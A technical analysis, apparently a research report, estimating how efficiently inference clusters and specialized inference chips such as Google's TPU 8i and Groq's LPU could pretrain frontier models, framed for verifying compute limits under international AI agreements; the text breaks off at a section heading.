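# Can inference clusters and scientific supercomputers train frontier AI models?

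## What pretraining demands of a cluster and how to measure a mismatch

Several proposals for international agreements on AI would halt or limit the training of new frontier models, the most capable models of their day, while letting operators keep running existing models. Under such an agreement, somebody has to sort the world's large computing clusters by use. The simplest method is to have each operator declare what a cluster is for, such as answering users' questions or simulating the climate. A verifier, perhaps a foreign government or an inspectorate, then decides how far to rely on the declaration. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes the goal as letting a company show that its chips serve customers and do not train new models.

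Suppose a state declares that a cluster of 50,000 accelerators (chips for the matrix arithmetic of AI, such as GPUs or Google's TPUs) is for science or for inference, which means running finished models to produce outputs. The declaration describes how the cluster is used, but hardware can often do more than its current use requires. A verifier would want to know whether the same cluster could pretrain a frontier model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of data. Most big clusters could do some of it, so a yes or no would not help the verifier much. A more useful measure is the number of accelerator-hours a pretraining run would need on the declared cluster, divided by the number it would need on the same chips in a cluster built for pretraining.

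### One training step

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Pretraining adjusts them by repeating one step about a million times. Each step begins with a forward pass, in which the accelerators run a large batch of text through the model, and the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) at every position. The backward pass then works through the layers in reverse to compute the gradient, which measures, for each parameter, how much the prediction error would change if that parameter moved slightly.

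One copy of the model would take too long to get through the data, so many copies, or replicas, process different parts of each batch at once. Each replica computes a different gradient, so an all-reduce operation sums the gradients and sends the total to every replica. The optimizer then uses the total to update the weights, and all replicas begin the next step with identical weights.

The all-reduce makes the whole cluster work in lockstep. Araujo, Chow and colleagues, who built networks for OpenAI's and Microsoft's largest training clusters, note in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) that the slowest transfer determines how long each round of communication lasts. When Meta trained Llama 3, tens of thousands of GPUs would pause or resume together. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that power demand swung by on the order of tens of megawatts as a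 result.

Serving needs only the forward pass. A request goes to one replica, which generates the answer token by token. The other replicas play no part, so an operator can put them in another building or switch them off. Traffic within each replica is still heavy, because a large model occupies many accelerators, but there is almost none between replicas.

### Arithmetic and memory

In the forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass costs about twice as much. Total training compute is therefore

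C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Meta gave the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which by this formula corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. Serving costs about 2 × N operations per token, a third as much.

For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of active parameters. Such a model divides part of each layer into many small sub-networks, called experts, and routes each token to only a few of them. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), Nvidia's report on its training software, uses as its main example the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token. Training it takes as much arithmetic per token as training a 37-billion-parameter model, but the cluster must hold all 685 billion parameters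 in memory because the next token may be routed to any expert.

Training and serving differ most sharply in their memory needs. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) puts the training state at 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a high-precision master copy of the weight, and 8 for the records kept by AdamW, the usual optimizer. Of these, a serving cluster stores only the weights, at 1 or 2 bytes each. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs 112 GB for training but 7 to 14 GB for serving. The training figure exceeds the 64 GB on one of the Intel GPU tiles used in the paper. Both tasks also need working memory. Training keeps intermediate results for the backward pass, and serving keeps a cache for every conversation in progress.

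### What each kind of parallelism sends

Engineers divide this load among accelerators in four main ways. The difference that matters for judging a cluster is what data each sends across the network and how often.

Data parallelism copies the model, divides the batch among the copies, and combines their gradients once per step. A common way to combine them is the ring all-reduce. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) uses it to link replicas in different buildings. Each of n participants cuts its gradient into n portions and passes partial sums to its neighbor. After n − 1 rounds, each participant holds one fully summed portion, and another n − 1 rounds carry these portions to everyone. In total, each participant sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of its gradient, a multiple that approaches 2 as the ring grows.

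Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within each layer across a group of accelerators. Each accelerator then has only a partial result, so the group must sum activations, the model's intermediate values, about four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of accelerators, called a stage, a run of consecutive layers and sends activations only between stages. This creates little traffic, but stages sit idle while the pipeline fills and drains. The ratio of idle to working time is (p − 1)/(v × m), where p is the number of stages, m is the number of pieces the batch is split into, and v is the number of separate chunks of layers per stage.

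Expert parallelism puts different experts on different accelerators. At every expert layer, tokens are sent to their experts and back in an all-to-all exchange. By the formula in Nvidia's report, each accelerator sends about T × K × h × (e − 1)/e values on the way out, where T is its number of tokens, K the experts per token, h the width of the model and e the number of accelerators sharing the experts. The return trip doubles the total. When experts span several servers, an unoptimized exchange can take up to 60% of training time, according to the report.

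The published dimensions of Llama 3 405B show how much these volumes differ. Meta split each replica 8 ways by tensor parallelism and 16 ways by pipeline parallelism, and ran 128 replicas on 16,384 GPUs. At the reported speed per GPU, a step of 16 million tokens took about 6 seconds. In that time each GPU sent roughly 240 GB for tensor parallelism, about 19 GB for data parallelism, and a few gigabytes for pipeline parallelism. At the cluster network's 50 GB per second, the tensor traffic alone would take almost 5 of the 6 seconds. Meta kept that traffic inside the server, where links are about nine times as fast. It ran data parallelism across the longest distances, since data parallelism can fetch weights in advance and tolerates delay.

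### Scale-up and scale-out networks

This ordering matches the way builders wire clusters. A scale-up network joins a small group of accelerators, called a pod, over very fast links. Llama 3's pods were eight-GPU servers. Nvidia's newer NVL72 systems have 72 GPUs per pod, and Google's training pods hold thousands of TPUs. A scale-out network joins the pods into a cluster, typically at about a tenth of the speed. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* counts 72 outward ports on a GB200 NVL72 rack, each running at 400 gigabits per second. That totals 28.8 terabits per second, or 50 GB per second for each GPU. Meta buys a variant with twice that bandwidth.

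Most scale-out networks for AI are fat trees, also called Clos networks. Accelerators connect to a bottom tier of switches, which connect to a second tier, and so on. If each tier has as much capacity going up as coming down, the network has full bisection bandwidth, meaning that every accelerator in any half of the cluster can send at full rate to the other half. This is expensive at scale. Araujo and colleagues calculate that with current switches and 800-gigabit links, three tiers reach only about 65,000 GPUs. Their design splits each link into eight slower ones on parallel networks, which connects 131,000 GPUs in two tiers with two-thirds of the optics.

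The cheaper option is oversubscription, which means providing less capacity at the upper tiers than the accelerators below could fill. Meta's training clusters are oversubscribed, so oversubscription alone doesn't show that a cluster is not for training. The Llama 3 network had full bandwidth within blocks of 3,072 GPUs and a 1:7 ratio between blocks; the later network that Salpekar and colleagues describe, for 100,000 GPUs in several buildings, has a ratio of 1:2.8. A short calculation suggests why the 1:7 ratio did little harm. Each block could hold 24 complete replicas of the model. If the rings for summing gradients run through one block before moving to the next, only one GPU in 24 sends data out of the block at any moment, and the upper tier had capacity for one in seven.

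Two other layouts are common outside GPU clusters. In a torus, each chip connects directly to its neighbors in a grid of two or more dimensions, with links that wrap around between opposite edges. Google uses a torus for TPU training, and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer uses a six-dimensional version. A torus suits ring all-reduces, which only involve neighbors, but traffic between distant chips must pass through every chip on the way. A dragonfly has densely connected groups of switches, with at least one direct link between every pair of groups. Messages therefore need only a few hops, and the machine needs fewer long cables. The American supercomputers Frontier and Aurora use this layout. Its short paths help scientific codes with irregular traffic, but a training job can congest the few links between two groups if its replicas are poorly placed across the groups.

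### A 671-billion-parameter example

Sarbakysh and Moskvin use DeepSeek-R1 as their example. It has the same design as DeepSeek-V3 and 671 billion parameters, or 685 billion with an auxiliary prediction module. Open models are still about this size. According to Nvidia (2026), Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active. The largest models are bigger; Salpekar and colleagues mention looking for a hardware fault in a model with 2 trillion parameters.

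Suppose each replica occupies one rack of 72 GPUs and a step takes 10 seconds. Ten seconds is a plausible middle value, since steps took about 6 seconds for Llama 3 and about 20 seconds in Meta's runs on 100,000 GPUs.

| Quantity | Whole replica (72 GPUs) | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for serving, 1–2 bytes per parameter | 0.67–1.34 TB | 9–19 GB |
| Training state, 16 bytes per parameter | 10.7 TB | 149 GB |
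| Gradients in the 2-byte BF16 format | 1.34 TB | 18.6 GB |
| Sent in one ring all-reduce | 2.7 TB | 37 GB |
| Average rate over a 10-second step | 268 GB/s | 3.7 GB/s |

At 50 GB per second, the all-reduce takes about 0.75 seconds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin compare this with serving, where they estimate that 72 GPUs producing 10,000 tokens per second each would send a total of about 1.4 megabytes of text per second.

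The requirement of 149 GB per GPU doesn't necessarily rule out chips with less memory, because operators can reduce it in three ways. The first is optimizer sharding, in which replicas divide the master weights and optimizer records between them. With ten racks, this lowers the requirement to about 48 GB per GPU. It adds no traffic, because one half of the ring all-reduce delivers summed gradients to whichever GPU holds that part of the optimizer, and the other half returns updated weights. Operators can also move optimizer records to the host computer's memory. Salpekar and colleagues measured about 60 milliseconds to fetch each gigabyte back, so fetching an unsharded 75 GB of records would add 4.5 seconds to every step unless it overlapped with computation. Finally, operators can discard activations and recompute them. Full recomputation adds a forward pass, which raises the arithmetic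 from 6 to 8 operations per parameter and token.

Expert traffic needs much more bandwidth than gradient traffic. Nvidia's software trains DeepSeek-V3 at 1,048 trillion operations per second on each GB200, or roughly 4,700 tokens per second. At that rate, each GPU sends around 1.2 TB of expert traffic in a 10-second step, about thirty times the gradient traffic, given the model's dimensions (a width of 7,168, eight routed experts per token and 58 expert layers) and 2 bytes per value. Sending this takes a second or two inside the rack but would take about 25 seconds over the outside network at 50 GB per second, which is why the example confines each replica to one rack.

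The example's 10-second step best fits a mid-sized run, and it understates the network that a very large cluster needs for the same model. At the speed just given, one rack processes 3.4 million tokens in 10 seconds, so 100,000 GPUs would process 4.7 billion. A batch that large wastes data, because beyond a critical batch size, extra tokens improve the model little. Epoch AI extrapolates that limit to 1.1 billion tokens even for a dataset of 2,000 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3's batches never exceeded 63 million tokens, enough to occupy only 18 or 19 racks for 10 seconds. A developer with 100,000 GPUs and a model of this size would have to shorten the step to 2.3 seconds or less, and the all-reduce would still take 0.75 seconds. A larger model eases the problem because it needs more arithmetic per token.

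### MFU and the Llama 3 baseline

Model FLOPs utilization, or MFU, measures how well a running job uses its chips. It is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that goes into the model's necessary calculations:

MFU = (6 × N × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak operations per second)

MFU falls when chips wait for the network or pipeline stages sit idle. Recomputing activations also lowers it, because the repeated work takes chip time but isn't counted in MFU.

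Llama 3 405B is old by the standards of the field, but few training runs of its size have such full public records. Meta trained it on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs, each with 80 GB of memory and a 400-gigabit Ethernet connection, in a three-tier fat-tree network that could connect about 24,000 GPUs. MFU fell from 43% on 8,192 GPUs to 41% on 16,384 because Meta kept the batch the same size, so each replica had half as much of it to fill its pipeline. The last stage, which trained on very long texts, ran at 38%. At 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, the full budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations would take about 26 million GPU-hours, or 67 days on 16,384 GPUs without interruptions.

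Other figures fall on either side of this range. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance reached 55.2% when training a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran et al., 2026) reports up to 57.4% on Google's TPUs, though with a model of only 7 billion parameters. Mixture-of-experts models tend to do worse. Nvidia's report found that large matrix multiplications, the work GPUs do best, take up about 70% of the running time for Llama 3 405B but under half for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model.

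MFU also depends on which peak speed it is measured against. The GB200 can do about 2,500 trillion operations per second in BF16 and twice as many in the 8-bit format FP8. Nvidia's 1,048 trillion on DeepSeek-V3 is therefore 42% of the BF16 peak but 21% of the FP8 peak. MFU can be compared between clusters only when the precision is the same.

### Why failures cost training more than serving

A stopped chip has no MFU. Goodput accounts for time lost to failures and restarts by measuring the share of a run's time spent on training progress that is kept.

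During 54 days of the Llama 3 run, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, 47 of them planned. The other 419 were unplanned, about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 30.1% of the unplanned interruptions, GPU memory 17.2%, software bugs 12.9%, and network switches and cables 8.4%. Automation handled nearly all of them. Only three required major manual intervention, and goodput stayed above 90%.

The all-reduce needs every replica, so one broken part can stop the whole training run and one slow part can delay it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes single slow GPUs holding back thousands of others, and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports the same of single servers in a cluster of 63. *MCCL* (2026) cites an average duration of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by network congestion, which is as long as more than 400 training steps of 10 seconds each.

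The time between failures shrinks in proportion to the size of the job. *MCCL* calculates that, counting cables alone, a cluster with 100,000 links between servers and switches would have its first failure within half an hour if each link lasts five years on average. Multiplying the number of GPUs by the hours between interruptions gives GPU-hours per interruption, which can be compared across job sizes.

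| Run | GPU-hours per interruption | Goodput |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, 16,384 GPUs (2024) | about 51,000 (unplanned only) | over 90% |
| Recurring Meta job, about 32,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | about 83,000 | 95–97% |
| Meta at 100,000 GPUs, fully synchronous (Salpekar and colleagues) | about 30,000 | 44% |
| Muse Wonder pretraining (2026) | about 47,000 | over 85% |

The last row is the best recent disclosure for a frontier model. Meta trained Muse Wonder on Prometheus, its cluster in Ohio, which Epoch AI estimates to have the computing power of 536,000 H100s. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures above for the training runs, and says that firmware fixes and other changes have since raised the interval between interruptions to more than 54,000 GPU-hours. Interruptions are therefore about as frequent per GPU-hour as they were for Llama 3,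 though the newer chips do more than twice as much work in each hour.

ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta* (2026), citing The Register, reports that more than 11% of the accelerators in Meta's Prometheus cluster have failed or sit idle as spares. Counting these against the run as well would lower its useful share of installed GPU-hours from 85% to about 76%.

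At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. A full restart takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or the 44% in the table. Part of the restart time grows with the cluster. Setting up connections takes 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. To avoid a full restart, they drop only the replica that contains the fault and let the others continue training. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall to 3 minutes, which would raise goodput to 80%. The network can also be designed to tolerate failures. In Araujo and colleagues' design, a GPU that loses one of its eight thin links keeps most of its bandwidth and the job continues.

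A serving fleet has this kind of tolerance by default. Suppose 100,000 GPUs are divided into 1,389 racks, each holding one replica, and interruptions occur at the Muse Wonder rate of one every 28 minutes. A fully synchronous job that loses 10 minutes to each interruption loses 35% of its running time, while the serving fleet loses one rack per interruption. Even if every repair took a whole day, about 51 racks would be down at any time, under 4% of capacity. The fleet's operator therefore has little reason to pay for spares on Meta's scale, fast restarts or failure-proof networks, and a cluster without them would be worse at training than one that had them and the same chips.

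New hardware makes disruptions more frequent. *SIGMA* (2025) reported 5.5 disruptions per day on just over 1,600 accelerators of a recently introduced type, or about one per 7,000 accelerator-hours. At that rate, a synchronous job on 100,000 of them would stop about every four minutes, before a ten-minute restart could finish.

### The efficiency penalty

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) divides a model's compute by the product of MFU and goodput to get the hardware compute that a run consumes, which is proportional to GPU-hours. In one of its comparisons, a configuration with a relative MFU of 0.84 got about 1.2 times as much model computation from the same hardware as one with 0.69.

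The efficiency penalty applies this to whole clusters. It is the number of accelerator-hours a run needs on a given cluster, divided by the number it would need on the same chips in a cluster built for pretraining:

Penalty = (MFU × goodput in the purpose-built cluster) / (MFU × goodput in the given cluster)

With 40% MFU and 90% goodput as the reference, a cluster with 25% MFU and 80% goodput would have a penalty of 1.8. If the cluster also had to use a training method that needs more data to produce an equally good model, the penalty would rise in proportion to the number of tokens. The penalty compares identical chips, so slow chips do not raise it; their lower peak performance reduces the cluster's total capacity instead. The penalty also excludes the months that engineers might spend adapting software.

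A run is still possible at a penalty of 2. Training with Llama 3's compute budget would take about 75 days on 16,384 H100s at 90% goodput. With a penalty of 2, it would take about 150 days, or 75 days on twice as many chips.

The 671-billion-parameter example gives bounds on how much a low-bandwidth network slows training. If each GPU has b gigabytes per second of bandwidth between racks, the all-reduce takes 37/b seconds, compared with 10 seconds of computation. A step takes as long as the slower of the two if they overlap perfectly, and as long as their sum if they don't overlap at all. At a tenth of the usual 50 GB per second, the all-reduce takes about 7.5 seconds, and the step takes between 1 and 1.75 times as long as computation alone. At a hundredth, the all-reduce takes 75 seconds, and the step takes between 7.5 and 8.5 times as long. Real overlap is imperfect because gradients become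 available only during the backward pass, which is about two-thirds of the computing time. On that assumption, the network starts to slow the run once b drops below about 5.6 GB per second, roughly a ninth of what a standard GB200 rack provides.

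## Chips designed for inference: Google's TPU 8i and Groq's LPU

A verifier could most easily trust a declaration that a cluster is used for inference if its chips could do nothing else. Several companies now sell chips for inference. In April 2026, Google split its TPU, the accelerator it designs for its own models and for cloud customers, into two chips of the same generation, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference, which allows a direct comparison. The previous generation, Ironwood, does both. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, report that the AI developer Anthropic has committed to over a million Ironwood chips, mainly for training but also for inference.

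A designer can specialize the chip itself, by changing its arithmetic units and memory, or the network that joins chips into pods and clusters. This matters to a verifier because an operator can recable a pod or add a faster network, but nobody can alter a finished chip.

### The 8t and the 8i compared

Most of the specifications below come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). The link speeds are from xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8*, and the 8i pod's total compute is from StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*. A PFLOP here means 10¹⁵ operations per second, and an EFLOP is 1,000 PFLOPs.

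| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Main use, according to Google | Large-scale pretraining | Sampling, serving and reasoning |
| Peak compute in the 4-bit format FP4 | 12.6 PFLOPs | 10.1 PFLOPs |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s |
| On-chip memory (SRAM) | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Scale-up links per chip | 19.2 Tb/s | 19.2 Tb/s |
| Scale-up layout | 3D torus | Boardfly |
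| Chips per pod | 9,600 | up to 1,152, of which 1,024 active |
| Peak FP4 compute per pod | 121 EFLOPs | 10.3 EFLOPs |
| Scale-out network per chip | 400 Gb/s | no published figure |

All of these figures come from Google or are calculated from Google's figures. In November 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page still listed both chips as "coming soon", so there are no independent measurements to compare these figures with.

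The 8i has a larger memory because of how models generate text. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's active weights and the cache of the conversation so far, and it does little arithmetic on each number it reads, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. Arithmetic is the limit in training, where thousands of tokens pass through the same weights together. Google gave the 8i a third more HBM than the 8t, with a third more bandwidth. It also gave the 8i three times the SRAM, which keeps more of the cache on the chip, and none of these changes makes the 8i worse at training.

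The 8i has about 20% less peak compute than the 8t. That figure is only a rough guide to training speed because it applies to FP4, which developers use less in training than in inference. xpu.pub notes that Google has withheld the 8t's speed in 8-bit and 16-bit formats. For the 8i, it infers about 10 PFLOPs in FP8 from a figure for the whole pod, which would mean that the chip is as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 4-bit ones. If so, and if the 8t is half as fast in FP8 as in FP4, as many chips are, the 8i would be faster than the 8t in FP8. But Google may have labeled one of the figures with the wrong format.

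The 8i also lacks SparseCores, small processors on the 8t that handle irregular memory access. They were originally built for recommendation systems, but they also help to sort tokens by expert and can sum results while the main arithmetic units keep working. Ibarra and colleagues report that moving one of these sums to the SparseCores on Ironwood raised serving throughput by 4% to 14% on prompts of about 8,000 tokens. The 8i instead has a Collectives Acceleration Engine, which performs sums across chips with very little delay. StorageReview points out that this would hardly speed up training, where arithmetic takes far longer than the delay the engine removes. Lacking SparseCores could therefore slow a training run by a few percent, but probably not much more.

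### How Boardfly works

Google's Boardfly layout is related to the dragonfly layout used in scientific supercomputers. Each board holds four linked chips and has 16 external links. Eight boards form a group of 32 chips, with copper cables joining every board to the other seven. These cables use 11 of each board's external links, leaving 5 per board, or 40 per group, enough for a direct link to each of 35 other groups. The links between groups run through optical circuit switches, which use mirrors to steer light from one fiber to another. The 36 groups form a pod of 1,152 chips.

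The longest route between two chips has seven hops, assuming that any chip on a board can reach the others in one hop. Data first crosses its own board to the chip with the right copper link, takes that link to the board with the optical connection to the destination group, and crosses that board. The optical link is the fourth hop. In the destination group, the data crosses a board, takes a copper link to the destination chip's board, and crosses that board. A simulation in *Shiftfly* (2026), a proposal for extending the layout, gives the same maximum.

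Google compares this with a torus of 1,024 chips arranged 8 by 8 by 16. Because the links wrap around, the farthest chip is halfway around each dimension, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops away.

Shorter routes help all-to-all traffic, such as the exchange of tokens at each expert layer, because every hop adds to the user's wait for the next token. Gupta and Mugazambi say latency improves by up to 50% for workloads with heavy communication.

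Each hop also uses link capacity, which matters for training too. Averaged over all pairs of chips, a message crosses 8 links in the torus and about 5 in Boardfly. In the 671-billion-parameter example, each accelerator sent 1.2 TB of expert traffic per 10-second step. According to StorageReview, Google's link speeds count both directions, so each TPU can send 1.2 TB per second. If engineers spread the experts evenly over all 1,024 chips, that traffic would occupy the links for at least 8 seconds of each step in the torus, but for as little as 5 in Boardfly. They would more likely use fewer chips per replica, which shortens the routes in both layouts. Either way, Google's inference layout suits the heaviest traffic in pretraining a mixture-of-experts model.

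The torus is still better for ring all-reduces, since separate rings can run along all three dimensions. According to StorageReview, Boardfly gives up some of the bandwidth for these operations. Rings still work in Boardfly because they need only a chain of direct links, and in the example, gradient traffic is about a thirtieth of expert traffic. A dense model such as Llama 3 would lose more, because its large tensor-parallel traffic also consists of all-reduces.

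ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* reports that the TPU 8i supports several network topologies, including Boardfly. *Shiftfly* proposes rearranging only the optical links between groups to connect more chips than one pod holds, using the existing type of switch and no extra ports. By its calculation, chips with about seven links each could in principle form a network of 391,910 chips with the same seven-hop maximum. That is a mathematical upper bound, and nobody has built anything like it, but it suggests that the limit of 1,152 chips comes from Google's choice of wiring rather than from the chip itself.

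### Pretraining on 8i pods

Memory is not the obstacle to training a frontier model on an 8i pod. The pod's 1,024 active chips have about 295 TB of HBM between them. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough for the training state of some 18 trillion parameters, not counting activations. The 671-billion-parameter example needs 10.7 TB, which would fit on 38 chips.

The difference in pod size matters more than the differences between the chips. An 8i pod has about a ninth as many active chips as an 8t pod and a twelfth of the peak compute, but it still has 14 times as many accelerators as the 72-GPU racks on which Nvidia's customers train frontier models. A whole replica fits inside an 8i pod, so tensor and expert traffic can stay on the scale-up links, and only gradients have to travel between pods.

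How fast they could travel is uncertain. Google built a new scale-out network for the 8t, called Virgo, with two layers of switches and full bandwidth between them. It joins up to 134,000 chips in one data center and gives each one 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second, the same as a GPU in a standard GB200 rack. StorageReview writes that Virgo connects both chip families, and *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes it as suited to both training and serving and as the foundation of Google's next accelerators, but both give figures only for the 8t. Virgo doesn't depend on the training chip, since *What’s next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026) also offers it for up to 80,000 Nvidia Rubin GPUs in one data center.

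If 8i pods lack Virgo, they probably use Google's general data center network, as ServeTheHome reports earlier TPUs did. Google says Virgo gives each chip up to four times the bandwidth of the previous generation, Ironwood. That implies about 100 gigabits (12.5 GB) per second for each Ironwood chip, which Google sells for large-scale training.

The network is fast enough in both cases. Suppose a developer trains the 671-billion-parameter model on 100,000 8i chips, or about 98 pods. The chips in each pod first sum their gradients over the scale-up links, and the pods then run a ring all-reduce. Each pod sends 2.7 TB per step, as each rack did in the earlier example, but 1,024 chips share the work, so each sends 2.6 GB. This takes 0.05 seconds with Virgo's bandwidth and 0.21 seconds with a quarter of it. If the chips train at the speed of a GB200, the limit on batch size means each step takes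 about 2.3 seconds. Even if communication and computation didn't overlap, the all-reduce would lengthen the step by 2% with Virgo and 9% without it.

If communication overlaps with computation, the scale-out network would slow this run only if it carried less than about 1.7 GB per second per chip, a thirtieth of the 8t's rate. Racks of 72 GPUs would need about 24 GB per second for the same job. A larger model of the same design would send more gradient data but also need more arithmetic per token, so the ratio of communication to computation would stay about the same.

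Lower reliability could add more chip-hours. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat gives a goodput target of over 97% for the 8t, which Google aims to reach through constant monitoring, automatic rerouting around broken links and optical switches that swap out failed hardware. Google has set no such target for the 8i, though its pods contain the same kind of switch. If 8i pods reached only the 85% that Meta reported for Muse Wonder, the run would need 1.14 times as many chip-hours as at 97%. The 8t also has a direct path from storage to chip memory, which speeds up loading data and saving checkpoints. A checkpoint of the example model would be about 8 TB, at 12 bytes per parameter. Google's managed storage now delivers 10 TB per second, but even at last year's 1 TB per second it could save a checkpoint in about 8 seconds.

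These numbers imply that an 8i cluster has an efficiency penalty of a factor of 1 to about 1.25, plus any losses inside the pod from weaker ring all-reduces and missing SparseCores. Since each chip also has 20% less peak compute, a developer would need roughly 1.25 to 1.55 8i chips to replace each 8t. This estimate is based on specifications because Google has not published a pretraining run on the 8i.

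Google describes the 8i as capable of more than inference. Vahdat writes that "both chips can run various workloads" and that specialization makes them more efficient. Gupta and Mugazambi say that both systems "support the full AI lifecycle", and Google markets the 8i for post-training as well as serving. Existing JAX, PyTorch and Keras code runs on either chip because the compiler adapts it to Boardfly. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* calls the 8i "inference-only", which may describe how most buyers will use it but contradicts Google's description.

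Such labels are imprecise. For example, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) covers five generations of training pods but omits Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU, on the grounds that it focuses on inference. But Google Cloud sells Trillium for "training and inference".

### The 8i Max and the 8tx

In November 2026, Google announced two more chips in the family. One of them, the 8i Max, is for models that process very long texts. It has twice the compute, SRAM and HBM bandwidth of the 8i, and *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) reports that it also has twice the HBM capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* derives a peak of about 20.2 PFLOPs in FP4, 1.6 times the 8t's.

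That reverses the comparison of peak compute, but only because the 8i Max consists of two 8i chips in one package. The balance between arithmetic and memory is unchanged. Google has not said what network the 8i Max uses. If each package has only the links of a single 8i, it would have half the network bandwidth per operation, and a training run would spend more of its time communicating. The more immediate problem for a verifier is that Google fits twice the silicon into the same rack space, so an estimate of a site's capacity based on its racks could be off by a factor of two if the verifier does not know which version the racks hold.

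The 8tx is the clearest example of using the network to specialize a chip. According to Tom's Hardware, it uses the same silicon as the 8t, the training chip, but connects it in a Boardfly network and pairs it with AMD processors instead of Google's own. Google sells it for confidential inference, in which the hardware isolates a customer's data and the model's weights while the chip processes them. On the product page, Google describes it as "also great for small-scale training".

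So the same chip is used for pretraining in one product and inference in another, and an inspector could not tell from the chip alone which kind of cluster it belonged to. Inspectors could also find these systems outside Google's own sites, since Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, says that customers can now install TPUs in their own data centers.

### Groq's LPU

Some inference chips differ far more from training hardware. The LPU, or language processing unit, comes from the startup Groq, and Nvidia now sells the current generation as the Groq 3. It has no HBM. According to Nvidia, each chip has 500 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 TB per second. That is 17 times the bandwidth of the 8i's HBM, but less than a five-hundredth of its capacity. The chips generate tokens very quickly if the operator spreads the model over enough of them.

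Nvidia's LPX rack holds 256 LPUs, with 128 GB of SRAM in total. That is less than the memory of a single mainstream GPU accelerator for large models, according to More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes*. Serving a one-trillion-parameter model with 1 byte per weight would take 2,000 LPUs, or eight racks, not counting memory for conversations. The same model's training state is 16 TB, which would take 32,000 LPUs in 125 racks, or 56 TPU 8i chips.

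More Than Moore lists each LPU at 1.2 PFLOPs in FP8, so those 32,000 chips could do about as much arithmetic as 7,700 GB200s. A cluster of 7,700 GB200s would hold dozens of replicas of the model and send mainly gradients between them. The LPU cluster would hold only one replica, so the tensor and expert traffic that a GPU cluster keeps within a rack or two would have to cross all 125 racks.

Moving part of the training state out of SRAM would help somewhat. An LPX rack also has 12 TB of DDR5, the much slower memory used in ordinary servers, according to *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX*, an unofficial guide. If the DDR5 held the master weights and optimizer records, the SRAM would need to hold only weights and gradients, or 4 TB, which takes 8,000 LPUs. But activations need space too. For a model with the dimensions of DeepSeek-V3, storing only the input to each expert layer and recomputing the rest takes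 about 0.8 MB per token. An otherwise empty LPU would be full after 600 tokens, and training batches contain tens of millions. Engineers could process a batch in small pieces, but the pieces would have to be very small or the cluster much larger.

A chip without HBM can still be used to train models if its maker plans for it. Cerebras builds processors from whole silicon wafers and now sells them largely for inference. In 2023 it released Cerebras-GPT, a family of models with up to 13 billion parameters, trained on 16 of its systems. The largest model's training state was around 208 GB, five times the SRAM on one wafer, so Cerebras kept the weights in a separate memory unit and streamed them to the wafers layer by layer. This required external memory and software built for the purpose, and frontier models are far larger than 13 billion parameters.

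Nvidia, by contrast, markets the LPU purely as an inference accelerator. It describes the LPX rack as an extension of the Vera Rubin NVL72, its current 72-GPU system, with GPUs and LPUs jointly computing every layer of a model. The unofficial guide assigns training to the GPUs and token generation to the LPUs. Given these numbers, a verifier could reasonably treat LPUs as useless for frontier pretraining. But the Rubin GPUs that Nvidia intends to run beside them are training hardware, so a declaration covering the whole installation would need to count them as such.

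## GPU serving fleets with the same chips and a thinner network

Few inference fleets use chips as specialized as Groq's LPU. Many serve models on the same GPUs that developers use for training, so any limit on pretraining has to come from the network between servers or racks, the storage, or the way the operator has grouped the machines.

### How a serving deployment works

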